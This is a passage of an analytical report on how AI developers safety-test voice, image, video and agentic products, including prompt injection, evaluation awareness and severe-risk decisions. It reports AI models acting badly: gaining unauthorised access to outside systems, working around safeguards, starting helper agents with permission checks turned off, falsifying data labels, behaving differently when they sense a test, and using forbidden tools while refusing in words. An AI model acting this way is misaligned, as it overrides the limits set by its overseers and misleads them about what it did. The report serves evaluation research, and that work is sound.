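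Google reported that it trained the model to follow developers' instructions to ask before high-stakes actions, and added a monitor that can require confirmation before payments, messages or changes to files. Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation. Google decided that the model didn't need an assessment under its framework for severe risks, because the model could only control browsers and mobile interfaces. That limit is looser than it sounds, since people can run a lot of other software through a browser.

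Google has since built computer use into its main models. When it added the feature to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had described special training against prompt injection but had not published research or red-team results to support it. For Gemini 3.x and Gemini 4, Google's *Computer use* page for developers lists a scanner that checks screenshots for hidden instructions, but developers have to turn it on. They can't know how much protection they lose by leaving it off unless Google publishes results with the scanner on and off, as Anthropic's browser test does for its own safeguards.

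### Combinations of tools

Tools that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read a user's private files and send messages can send those files to a stranger, while an agent with only one of these abilities is fairly safe from data theft. OpenAI expected prompt injection to have a potentially higher impact on ChatGPT agent than on earlier products because the agent could use more tools at once.

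The number of pairs grows quickly. With *k* tools, there are

*k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs. Ten tools give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. The number of groups of three grows faster still, from 120 to 1,140. Order can matter too, because reading a hostile email before opening the company's accounts is riskier than doing it afterwards.

Anthropic's prompt-injection tests for Fable 5.1 covered at most 201 different scenarios, including the 37 in Gray Swan's benchmark. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools, so spreading the scenarios evenly over them would give each pair about one.

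Developers can sort tools by whether they read material from strangers, reach private data or change something in the outside world, then concentrate on combinations that do all three rather than test every pair of tools equally. This reduces the work a lot, but it depends on sorting the tools correctly. For example, a calendar may look as if it only holds private data, but strangers can write in it by sending invitations.

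Tools added after launch are harder to test. Connecting a new tool to an agent that already has 20 creates 20 new pairs of tools, and the agent's developer may never have seen the new one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of its 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent's developer, the toolmaker and the customer may each test their own part without anyone testing the combination.

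Responsibility is especially unclear for products that let businesses build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

### Most agents have no published safety results

The index covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about each one and invited the companies to correct the entries. They found that:

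- 4 of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 23 had no information about testing by outsiders, and only 3 had documented outside tests.

The AI Agent Index website lists four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy as disclosing agent safety evaluations. Even that count is generous, because it includes Google's computer-use model, whose card gives no safety rates.

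A company may test its product without publishing anything, so the index measures disclosure, not testing. Only four companies sent substantive comments, so the index may have missed much unpublished testing. But customers can't rely on tests they don't know about. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent and no outside testing for Perplexity's Comet browser, one of the most autonomous products in the index, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection.

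Nearly all of the 30 agents use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so tests of those models provide some evidence about the products built on them. But a product may lack the model developer's safeguards. For example, a company that puts Fable 5.1 in its own browser can't assume that the browser will match the 0% attack rate Anthropic measured with safeguards on.

### Are agents well tested?

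There is a fairly strong case that the leading agents are now among the better-tested AI products. Anthropic publishes attack rates with and without safeguards for several kinds of tool and uses attackers that improve through practice. Government institutes helped create one of its benchmarks. By contrast, OpenAI's card for GPT-Live has no score for interruptions or background noise. Prompt injection is also easier to grade than many other harms, because a program can often check whether the agent sent the message or changed the file.

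But these tests mostly use imitation websites and mailboxes, which can differ from real conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but some involved the websites of US government agencies. Testers who copy a website may not think to reproduce the circumstances that lead an agent to make such a mistake.

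A simulation can also fail as a safety measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a supposedly simulated test was connected to the real internet and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit covers much more than tool use, so the 43% may not apply to the prompt-injection tests, but it is still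 a reason to doubt that an agent will behave the same way in a real mailbox as in a simulated one.

Simulated tests can also exaggerate the danger. Few real attackers can practise on the exact task an agent will perform and then try 200 times. The published rates are much more useful for comparing models and safeguards under the same conditions than for predicting how often users will be harmed.

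Developers can make the tests more realistic. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its audit to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Developers can also monitor how their own staff use an agent before release. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safeguards or started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored, so a test with a few hundred scenarios would probably have missed them.

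## Does a new modality change the risk of catastrophic misuse?

An agent that pays a fake invoice harms one company. Safety frameworks cover far larger harms, such as an epidemic started by someone who learned from a model how to make a virus. OpenAI has repeatedly had to decide whether a new modality calls for new tests for these harms:

| Launch | Decision on severe risks | Severe-risk tests of the new modality |
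|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Inherited GPT-4's assessment | None reported |
| GPT-4o voice, August 2024 | Voice adds no meaningful risk | Persuasion only |
| Sora, December 2024 | Persuasion is the only relevant risk | None reported |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | No new tests triggered | None |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology | Biology, cyberattacks and AI research |
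| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Treated as High in biology | Expert review of pictures |
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Not plausibly High without help from other models | None reported |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Below High, but biology safeguards kept | Biology and cyber questions answered in pictures |

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

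### Inheriting the old assessment

OpenAI applied GPT-4's assessments for weapons and self-replication to GPT-4V because it judged that image input added little to either risk. The red teamers' evidence was mixed. GPT-4V could understand complex diagrams from scientific papers, and it sometimes assessed new scientific claims well. But it merged neighbouring labels and missed mathematical symbols.

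These mistakes made the decision reasonable. Still, OpenAI reported no direct test of whether people do better at laboratory work when they can show the model a photograph than when they have to describe the problem in words.

OpenAI ran new severe-risk tests for GPT-4o, but mostly in text. In the biology test, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. In the cybersecurity test, GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking puzzles. It solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources.

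OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk in all these areas and concluded that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase" severe risks. This is mostly convincing for hacking, since a model that can't break into a computer by typing commands won't be able to do it by speaking. The exception is a break-in that starts with the attacker phoning an employee and talking them into giving up a password, which the hacking puzzles didn't test.

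In biology, images probably matter more than voice. OpenAI mentioned in a discussion of benefits to science, outside its risk ratings, that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in a picture of bacterial growth. A novice may not know how to describe contamination in words, so a text model can't easily give this help. GPT-4o was unreliable at interpreting such pictures, but a later model might not be.

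### Persuasion by voice and video

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice for only one severe risk, persuasion. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race wasn't close. Some heard an audio clip and others had a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human speaking. OpenAI then measured how far participants' preference between the parties had shifted.

OpenAI rated voice as low risk because the model was no more persuasive than a human. The AI clips had 78% of the persuasive effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

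That comparison leaves out cost. If a campaign could hold 100 AI conversations for the price of one human conversation, it could produce about 65 times the total effect for the same money, assuming the effects on different people add up. The study also didn't cover impersonation, which is what the invoice fraudster would use a voice for.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk higher for text than for voice. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put text just inside OpenAI's medium category. The ratings don't show that text is more persuasive than voice, because the text study measured opinions on political topics, the voice study measured party preference, and the two used different human baselines.

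Four months later, OpenAI judged that weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy were beyond Sora's scope as a video generator. It thought persuasion might be a risk, because people could use Sora for impersonation, misinformation and manipulation. It limited depictions of well-known people and added ways to trace videos back to Sora, but reported no study of how persuasive the videos were. It could have adapted its voice study by showing people generated and human-made videos, with and without a label.

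OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the framework no longer covered the only severe risk OpenAI had identified in Sora. The Sora 2 card lists no section on severe risks in its contents, even though Sora 2 added speech and more realistic motion. The GPT-Live card mentions red teaming for scams and manipulation but reports no persuasion study. OpenAI therefore published much stronger evidence about persuasion for its 2024 voice model than for GPT-Live, the more natural voice model it released two years later.

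### Pictures from a model that OpenAI had already rated

When GPT-4o gained image generation in March 2025, OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations". It gave no reason, unlike in the GPT-4V footnote. In the same document, OpenAI warned that without safeguards the system could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons.

This decision has a plausible defence. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk in biology, and a model with too little knowledge to help in writing can't draw a useful diagram from that knowledge. But the earlier tests scored only written answers, so they couldn't show whether a diagram made instructions easier for a novice to follow.

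Results published a few months later also cast some doubt on GPT-4o's low rating. The ChatGPT agent system card reported scores on 350 virology troubleshooting questions that combined text with images. Every model tested, including GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%. This suggests that the text tests had left out something relevant, though one multiple-choice test wouldn't have been enough to change the rating, and OpenAI may have used a newer version of GPT-4o.

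### ChatGPT agent: when small changes add up

OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent much more fully, testing it in all three areas of the framework. The company treated the agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Recent improvements that might each look minor could together take a model across it. Inherited assessments generally have this weakness. Suppose each launch raises a novice's chance of success by 20%, and the developer runs new tests only if the chance has risen by 25% since the last launch. After four launches, the chance has doubled without any new test. A developer can avoid this by comparing each product with the last one it fully tested.

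Outside evidence suggests that tools helped with some tasks but not others. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that required many sources, and about as well on tasks that didn't. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions chosen the same way, the agent did no better than o3.

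OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. The experts thought the agent would be particularly useful to people with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a partly experienced person by months.

Tools made some of the tests harder to run. Because browsing can inflate scores, OpenAI focused on the hacking puzzle results obtained without it. The agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. It also showed no improvement on tasks related to AI research. The agent apparently changed during SecureBio's testing and began answering after one short step instead of a long search. Its scores on two sets of biology questions then fell below o3's. Those results may be a poor guide to the agent that users received.

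### Images 2.0: an expert finds dangerous pictures

By April 2026, OpenAI had come to accept that an image generator might be relevant to biological weapons risk. A bioweapons expert checked infographics from OpenAI's Images 2.0 and judged that, in "limited cases", they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task.

OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it would use for a model with High capability in biology. It adapted its biology policy for images and used an automated monitor to check every input and output against it. It also used automated systems and human reviewers to look for repeated misuse, and said it would suspend some of the accounts responsible.

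The finding is important, but it doesn't show that pictures are more dangerous than text. OpenAI didn't publish how many pictures the expert reviewed, how many raised concern, or how they compared with written answers to the same requests. Some of the dangerous information may also have come from web searches in thinking mode.

The safeguards made sense even if the image generator could provide no information that the text model couldn't. If a company blocks dangerous biology in written answers but not in pictures, a user can get around the block by asking for a poster, so the image generator would still increase the risk.

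OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images and reported that its recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems, without giving figures. In July 2025, OpenAI had published results for the biology monitor in ChatGPT agent, which had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on difficult examples. With the same recall, the image monitor would have missed about 16% of the harmful images. That would be fewer than 125 images, because OpenAI must have included some harmless ones to measure precision. The true number could be much lower, because OpenAI may have improved its text systems after July 2025.

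OpenAI ruled out dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and AI research without testing for them, arguing that an image model can't write and run code in a way that would make it dangerous in those areas. However, a picture can contain code that someone copies and runs, and OpenAI tested cyber capability in its next major image model.

### Do expert review and graded answers measure the same thing?

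OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with biology and cybersecurity questions it already used for text models. It told each image model to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards anyway. It published no scores and didn't mention any expert review of the pictures.

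These results don't contradict the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because the expert judged whether a finished picture could help someone, while the graded questions tested whether the image model could work out a correct answer and write it legibly.

A model could do badly on the graded questions and still draw dangerous pictures. For example, a user might paste in a long technical document and ask for a simple diagram of the steps. The user has already supplied the knowledge, so the model only has to present it clearly. A low score might also reflect the format, since a model that reasons well over several pages may do worse when all its working has to fit in one picture.

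Conversely, a model could answer hard questions correctly but draw confusing diagrams. Its score would be a reason for concern about what it knows, though a novice might learn more from its text than from its diagrams.

The graded test is easier to repeat and allows comparison with text models. Expert review is closer to how someone would misuse an image generator, but it depends on one person's judgement of what a novice could follow. To check that judgement, OpenAI could give novices a harmless laboratory procedure either as text or as a diagram drawn by the model, and count their mistakes. If the diagram made no difference, OpenAI could rely more on its text results. If the diagram led to far fewer mistakes, even a model with average knowledge of biology would need its own assessment.

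### GPT-Live: when is it safe to rely on another model's tests?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that GPT-Live couldn't plausibly reach the High threshold in any area without the stronger model it can pass requests to. When it passes one on, the stronger model's safeguards apply. OpenAI also built monitors that can interrupt or end a call if they detect a potentially harmful conversation.

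This reasoning is sound only if the safeguards work as well on a request from GPT-Live as on one from a user. Suppose someone asks about a virus over a long and increasingly suspicious conversation, and GPT-Live passes on a short, neutral question. The stronger model may then lack the context that would have made it refuse. OpenAI could test this by running known dangerous conversations both through GPT-Live and directly with the stronger model, but its card gives no results for dangerous biology.

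For cyberattacks, OpenAI relied on the fact that GPT-Live couldn't run code and had few tools of its own. It promised to reassess its cyber safeguards before adding more tools. This is a good use of an inherited assessment because OpenAI stated what the decision depends on and what would require revisiting it.

OpenAI skipped the AI research tests for its voice model, GPT-Live, because it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. This reasoning works only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is below the threshold, since a weaker model should then be below it too. If GPT-5.5 Thinking is above the threshold, GPT-Live could be weaker and still be above it. The GPT-Live card doesn't give GPT-5.5 Thinking's rating for AI research, so readers have to look it up elsewhere.

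The model also has to be weaker at the skill that matters. General intelligence tests are a reasonable guide to ability in AI research, but they would be a poor guide to ability in persuasion or in coaching someone through a physical task. A model that listens and speaks at the same time may do better at those than a more intelligent model that only writes.

### Do images and video help in a laboratory?

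The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virology experiments. Many of its questions include images.

Even models that aren't among the leaders can now match experts on this test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open model built for programming that scored roughly as well as the experts but no better than other open models.

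A high score shows that a model can answer the questions, but not how much the images helped. Testers could measure that by replacing each image with the description a novice would write after looking at it. If the model's score fell sharply, image input would be giving novices help they couldn't get by typing.

Models also help novices answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with several biology tests, including the virology one. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. They did better on every test except a set of long virology questions, where the two groups did about equally well.

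The results were much less dramatic when people had to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

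Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

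The trial by Hong and colleagues can't separate the effect of images from the effect of the models in general, because they didn't randomly assign anyone to use text alone. About 60% of participants with access to models uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But people may have uploaded more photographs when their cells were dying, which could hide a real benefit.

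Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text at teaching skills such as keeping cells free of contamination. If so, a model that could watch a novice through a camera and correct each movement might help more than one that only answered questions. A video generator could also help if its demonstrations were accurate, which is a reason to revisit the view that biology is outside a video tool's scope.

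The trial is weak evidence that current models are safe. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial probably would not have detected even a doubling of the odds of success. It also ended in August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

A new trial could test modalities directly by giving three groups the same model, with one limited to text, one able to send photographs, and one using live video. Growing cells would be a practical task because many novices can succeed at it. The trial would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Hong and colleagues saw on that task. That is too much work for every launch, but developers could share the cost of one trial and use the results to decide when a text assessment is good enough.

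## Are new modalities tested as thoroughly as text?

Judging by what OpenAI publishes, voice, images and video get less testing than text, while tools get about as much. Independent benchmarks suggest that this matters. Models usually refuse a harmful request whether the user types or speaks it, but other safeguards often weaken with pictures, sound or tools.

### Six measures of depth

A developer can test a product thoroughly in one way and barely at all in another. Six measures together give a reasonable picture:

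- the range of harms that the developer scores separately
- the number of test items, such as prompts, tasks or attacks
- whether the developer uses native tests or only converts text ones
- whether outsiders test the product, and how many
- whether the developer tests the new modality for severe risks
- how long the testing lasts

Testing many types of harm matters because an average can hide a weakness in one of them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see the world from the user's viewpoint, sorts spoken requests into six types of harm. Some models gave unsafe answers much more often for certain types than they did overall.

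The number of test items matters most for rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behaviour.

The table compares OpenAI's launches since 2024 with Astra, its flagship text model. The tester count and hours for ChatGPT agent come from VentureBeat.

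| Launch | Harms scored | Test items | Native tests | Outside testers | Severe-risk tests | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | Forbidden content, voice imitation, identifying speakers, inferences | Not stated for the main safety tests | Some | More than 100 | Persuasion only | Early March to late June |
| Sora, 2024 | Nudity, elections, recognising children | About 200 per category, about 500 for elections | Yes | In nine countries, number not stated | None reported | September to December |
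| GPT-4o images, 2025 | Forbidden content, bias, recognising children | Thousands | Yes | Yes, number not stated | None | Not stated |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Forbidden content, risky actions, prompt injection | Not stated for the main safety tests | Yes | 16 researchers, plus other groups | Biology, cyberattacks, AI research | 40 hours for the 16 researchers |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Five kinds of content | "Thousands" | Yes, but no score for sound | Yes, number not stated | None reported | Not stated |
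| Images 2.0, 2026 | Forbidden pictures, dangerous biology | 3,112 prompts | Yes | One biology expert | Expert review of pictures | Not stated |
| GPT-Live, 2026 | Eight kinds of conversation | Not stated | Partly | Yes, number not stated | None reported | Not stated |
| Images 2.5, 2026 | Five policy areas and "other" | Not stated | Yes | None mentioned | Biology and cyber questions | Not stated |
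| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Chat harms, teenagers' safety, health, false claims, prompt injection, agent mistakes, deception | Includes 54,218 coding tasks and 1,810 prompt-injection attacks | Yes for tools, a reused set for pictures | Gray Swan, Apollo, UK AI Security Institute | Yes, rated Critical in cybersecurity | Three days for Apollo, total not stated |

Much of the testing of Astra, a "text" model, covers its use of tools. OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with Astra to look for unauthorised actions. It also put the model in simulated workplaces and scored seven kinds of unwanted outcome, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data.

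OpenAI tested Astra's image input much less than its text input. It reran one set of tests first used for ChatGPT agent, which measure whether the model responds safely to harmful requests. They don't measure how often it refuses harmless ones, although OpenAI does measure this for text.

Voice also gets a weaker test of emotional reliance than text does. OpenAI tested Astra in long conversations with simulated users who responded to what the model said, and it judged every reply. It tested GPT-Live with prepared prompts and reported no such simulations. A voice model that someone talks to every night is probably at least as likely to encourage dependence as a text chatbot, so it should be tested at least as thoroughly.

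OpenAI has also published less about the time and people involved in its testing since 2024. It gave testing dates for GPT-4o's voice and Sora, but not for any of its later voice, image or video products in the table.

Astra is a demanding comparison because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. Other text models can get much shorter write-ups, as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did when OpenAI covered them in an appendix to Astra's card. Part of the difference between Astra and GPT-Live therefore reflects how dangerous Astra could be, rather than a preference for testing text.

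### How long does testing last?

Press reports of rushed testing mostly concern severe risks, and they don't suggest that new modalities always get the least time.

GPT-4o is the best-known case. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

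OpenAI released GPT-4o's text features first and held back the new voice mode. This let it test voice for longer than text before release, without delaying the whole product. Outside testers continued working until late June, after the text launch.

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside groups had only days to test some newer models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said automation and other improvements had made its testing more efficient. Automation can make it faster to rerun old tests, but it helps less when people first have to work out how a new modality might fail.

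Short tests can also make a flagship model's results hard to interpret. Apollo tested Astra for three days, and the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. For these two reasons, Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

### Less testing or less disclosure?

GPT-Live's card is five pages long. Astra's is more than 20 times as long, partly because it includes appendices about other products. OpenAI may have tested GPT-Live less, or published less of its testing.

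OpenAI may also have had less new work to do, because it based the safeguards for Images 2.5 on those for Images 2.0. It had based those on the safeguards for Images 1.5, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). A short card can be reasonable if the company has checked that the old safeguards still work.

If outside testers published how long they worked and what they found, it would be easier to tell whether companies are testing new modalities less or just disclosing less. The European Commission could also compare public cards with the fuller reports that companies prepare under the EU code. If the reports contained many more tests, the problem would be disclosure.

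Independent tests provide weaker evidence of how thoroughly a developer tested. If a product fails an ordinary test that its card doesn't mention, the developer may never have run such a test, which would mean it tested too little, or it may have known about the failure and launched anyway.

OpenAI could settle most of this itself by publishing the number of prompts, testers and hours for each launch.

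### What surveys of testing have found

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found that most safety evaluations covered text. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found few for other modalities.

The overwhelming majority of safety benchmarks still measure text, according to a survey of 210 of them cited in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026).

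Developers of speech models often publish no safety results. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) read the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 models that accept speech. Only 11 models had documented safety evaluations, and three more addressed safety without specifying the languages tested. Only three of the 38 had a documented evaluation in any language besides English. The survey mostly reflects openly available models, since just four were proprietary.

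A model can be thoroughly documented and still be unsafe. Phi-4-Multimodal was among the best-documented models in the survey, with safety tests in eight languages, but it gave harmful or borderline answers to as many as 44% of requests when Savoldi and colleagues tested it.

Companies have also disclosed less in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, gave developers an average score of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although its criteria changed. If companies are publishing less about everything, a model card with little detail about testing is weaker evidence that the company did little testing.

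Outside the leading companies, tool use also gets less thorough testing than text. Most products in the AI Agent Index had no published safety results, so the detailed agent testing that OpenAI and Anthropic do isn't typical.

### The same harmful requests in different forms

Outside researchers can check whether text results carry over by giving a model the same harmful request in several forms. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniSAFE* with 15 models that handle both text and pictures. They wrote descriptions of 781 harmful pictures and 1,226 harmful texts, then turned each description into three or four kinds of request, for 6,802 tests.

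Pan and colleagues used their 24 forms to test 11 models that accept text, pictures, video and sound. The closed models were all from Google's Gemini family, because only Gemini let developers send text, pictures and sound together. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese.

These are some of the results for leading models, where lower is safer:

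| Source | Model and failure | Simpler form | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5, harmful output from typed requests | 6.2% (text reply) | 26.4% (picture) |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, harmful output from typed requests | 36.4% (text reply) | 44.0% (picture) |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5, harmful picture | 26.4% (typed request) | 34.8% (combining uploaded pictures) |
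| Pan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmful answer | 7.3% (one modality) | 11.3% (text, sound and pictures or video) |
| Pan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, harmful answer | 6.8% (one modality) | 27.5% (text, sound and pictures or video) |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, harmful request not refused | 17.5% (typed) | 7.9% (spoken) |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, repeated a secret | 23.9% (typed) | 77.7% (spoken) |

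In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 was about four times as likely to produce a harmful picture as a harmful text. But the tests used different subjects for text and pictures, so the modality may not explain the whole gap.

The comparison between two ways of requesting a picture is fairer because both used the same 781 targets. GPT-5's failure rate rose by 8 percentage points when the request combined several uploaded pictures, while Gemini 2.5's barely changed. When GPT-5 answered in text, including a picture in the request didn't always make it less safe. In one test, its failure rate was 5.5%, slightly below its rate for text-only requests.

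A low failure rate can also mean that a model couldn't do the task. Show-o, an open model, produced no harmful text in one test with pictures. Its average risk score was exactly 1 on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so it never refused and was probably too weak to give a harmful answer.

Pan and colleagues count only requests that the model understood, so this problem affects their results less. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than its predecessor when a request used one modality, but more than twice as badly when a request combined text, sound and pictures or video. If Google had tested only one modality at a time, it could have concluded that the new model was at least as safe as the old one.

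Safety training may explain part of the gap. Pan and colleagues trained an open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, on text-only safety examples. Its rate of harmful answers to typed requests fell from 15.6% to 5.7%, but its rate for requests that combined text, pictures and sound fell only from 61.3% to 40.1%. Training on examples with pictures reduced the rate for combined requests more, to 25.2%.

The results for speech are more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, which supports OpenAI's 2024 conclusion about GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech.

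However, Gemini 3 Pro was much worse at protecting secrets, such as account numbers and passwords for software, in speech than in text. Wang and colleagues count a failure when the model repeats a secret from the user's request. Repeating it is often harmless if the user is alone, but there is no obvious reason for the model to be so much less careful in speech, where somebody else might overhear.

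Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse spoken attacks. In *AHELM* (2025), GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4% of a fixed set of these attacks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o refused 98.9% when another program transcribed the speech first. But researchers had designed the attacks for GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness they exploited. A new set of attacks might have produced a smaller gap between the two companies' models.

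### Risks that a transcript leaves out

Some requests are risky only because of who is speaking or who can hear the answer. Wang and colleagues wrote requests with harmless wording, such as how to drill holes in a wall, and presented them in either an adult's or a child's voice. An assistant should tell a child who asks such a question to get help from an adult.

When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o Audio requests in a child's voice, it answered every one as if an adult had asked. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account 39.5% of the time. When the team instead stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

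The leading speech models usually detected the cue but didn't use it when answering the original question, even though the instructions had reminded them that the voice and background might matter. When Wang and colleagues asked directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child, the models usually answered correctly.

OpenAI's voice tests left open whether synthetic speech hides failures that real speech would reveal. Wang and colleagues repeated four of their own tests with people reading the same scripts, and the average scores changed by only about 3 points. The readers weren't distressed callers on bad phone lines, so this doesn't settle the question. But it suggests that OpenAI should worry less about using synthetic speech and more about whether its prompts include risks that depend on the voice.

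Savoldi and colleagues recorded researchers in their project reading harmful requests aloud in five languages, and compared models' answers to the recordings with their answers to typed versions. For most of the open models, adding any audio made harmful or borderline answers more common, and speech increased them further. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. A developer that tests voice only in English could underestimate the unsafe rate in other languages by about half.

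OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 1.1%. But another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request, so better comprehension could raise its unsafe rate.

Poor perception is also a common cause of ordinary mistakes with pictures. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These errors matter for blind people who rely on a model's descriptions, and for agents that have to click the right button.

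The exam tested accuracy, not refusals, so it doesn't show that models are more willing to help with harmful requests that contain pictures. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so 73% isn't the share of everyday mistakes caused by poor vision.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

When a model has tools, its reply can look safe even when its actions aren't. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine and finance, then asked them to do things the rules forbade. Across 17,420 runs, all six models sometimes used a forbidden tool and then refused the request in their final message.

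This still happened 219 times when the model had instructions to check that each action was authorised. A grader who read only the final message would have marked all 219 cases as safe.

Not all of these cases would have been serious. By definition, the final message contained none of the planted private data, so a model that only looked up a patient's records may have revealed nothing to the user. A forbidden payment or deletion would be much worse, because refusing afterwards wouldn't undo it.

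Switching between cautious and tool-encouraging instructions could also change the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A business that writes its own instructions for an agent can't assume that the developer's results will apply.

### Is text the right standard?

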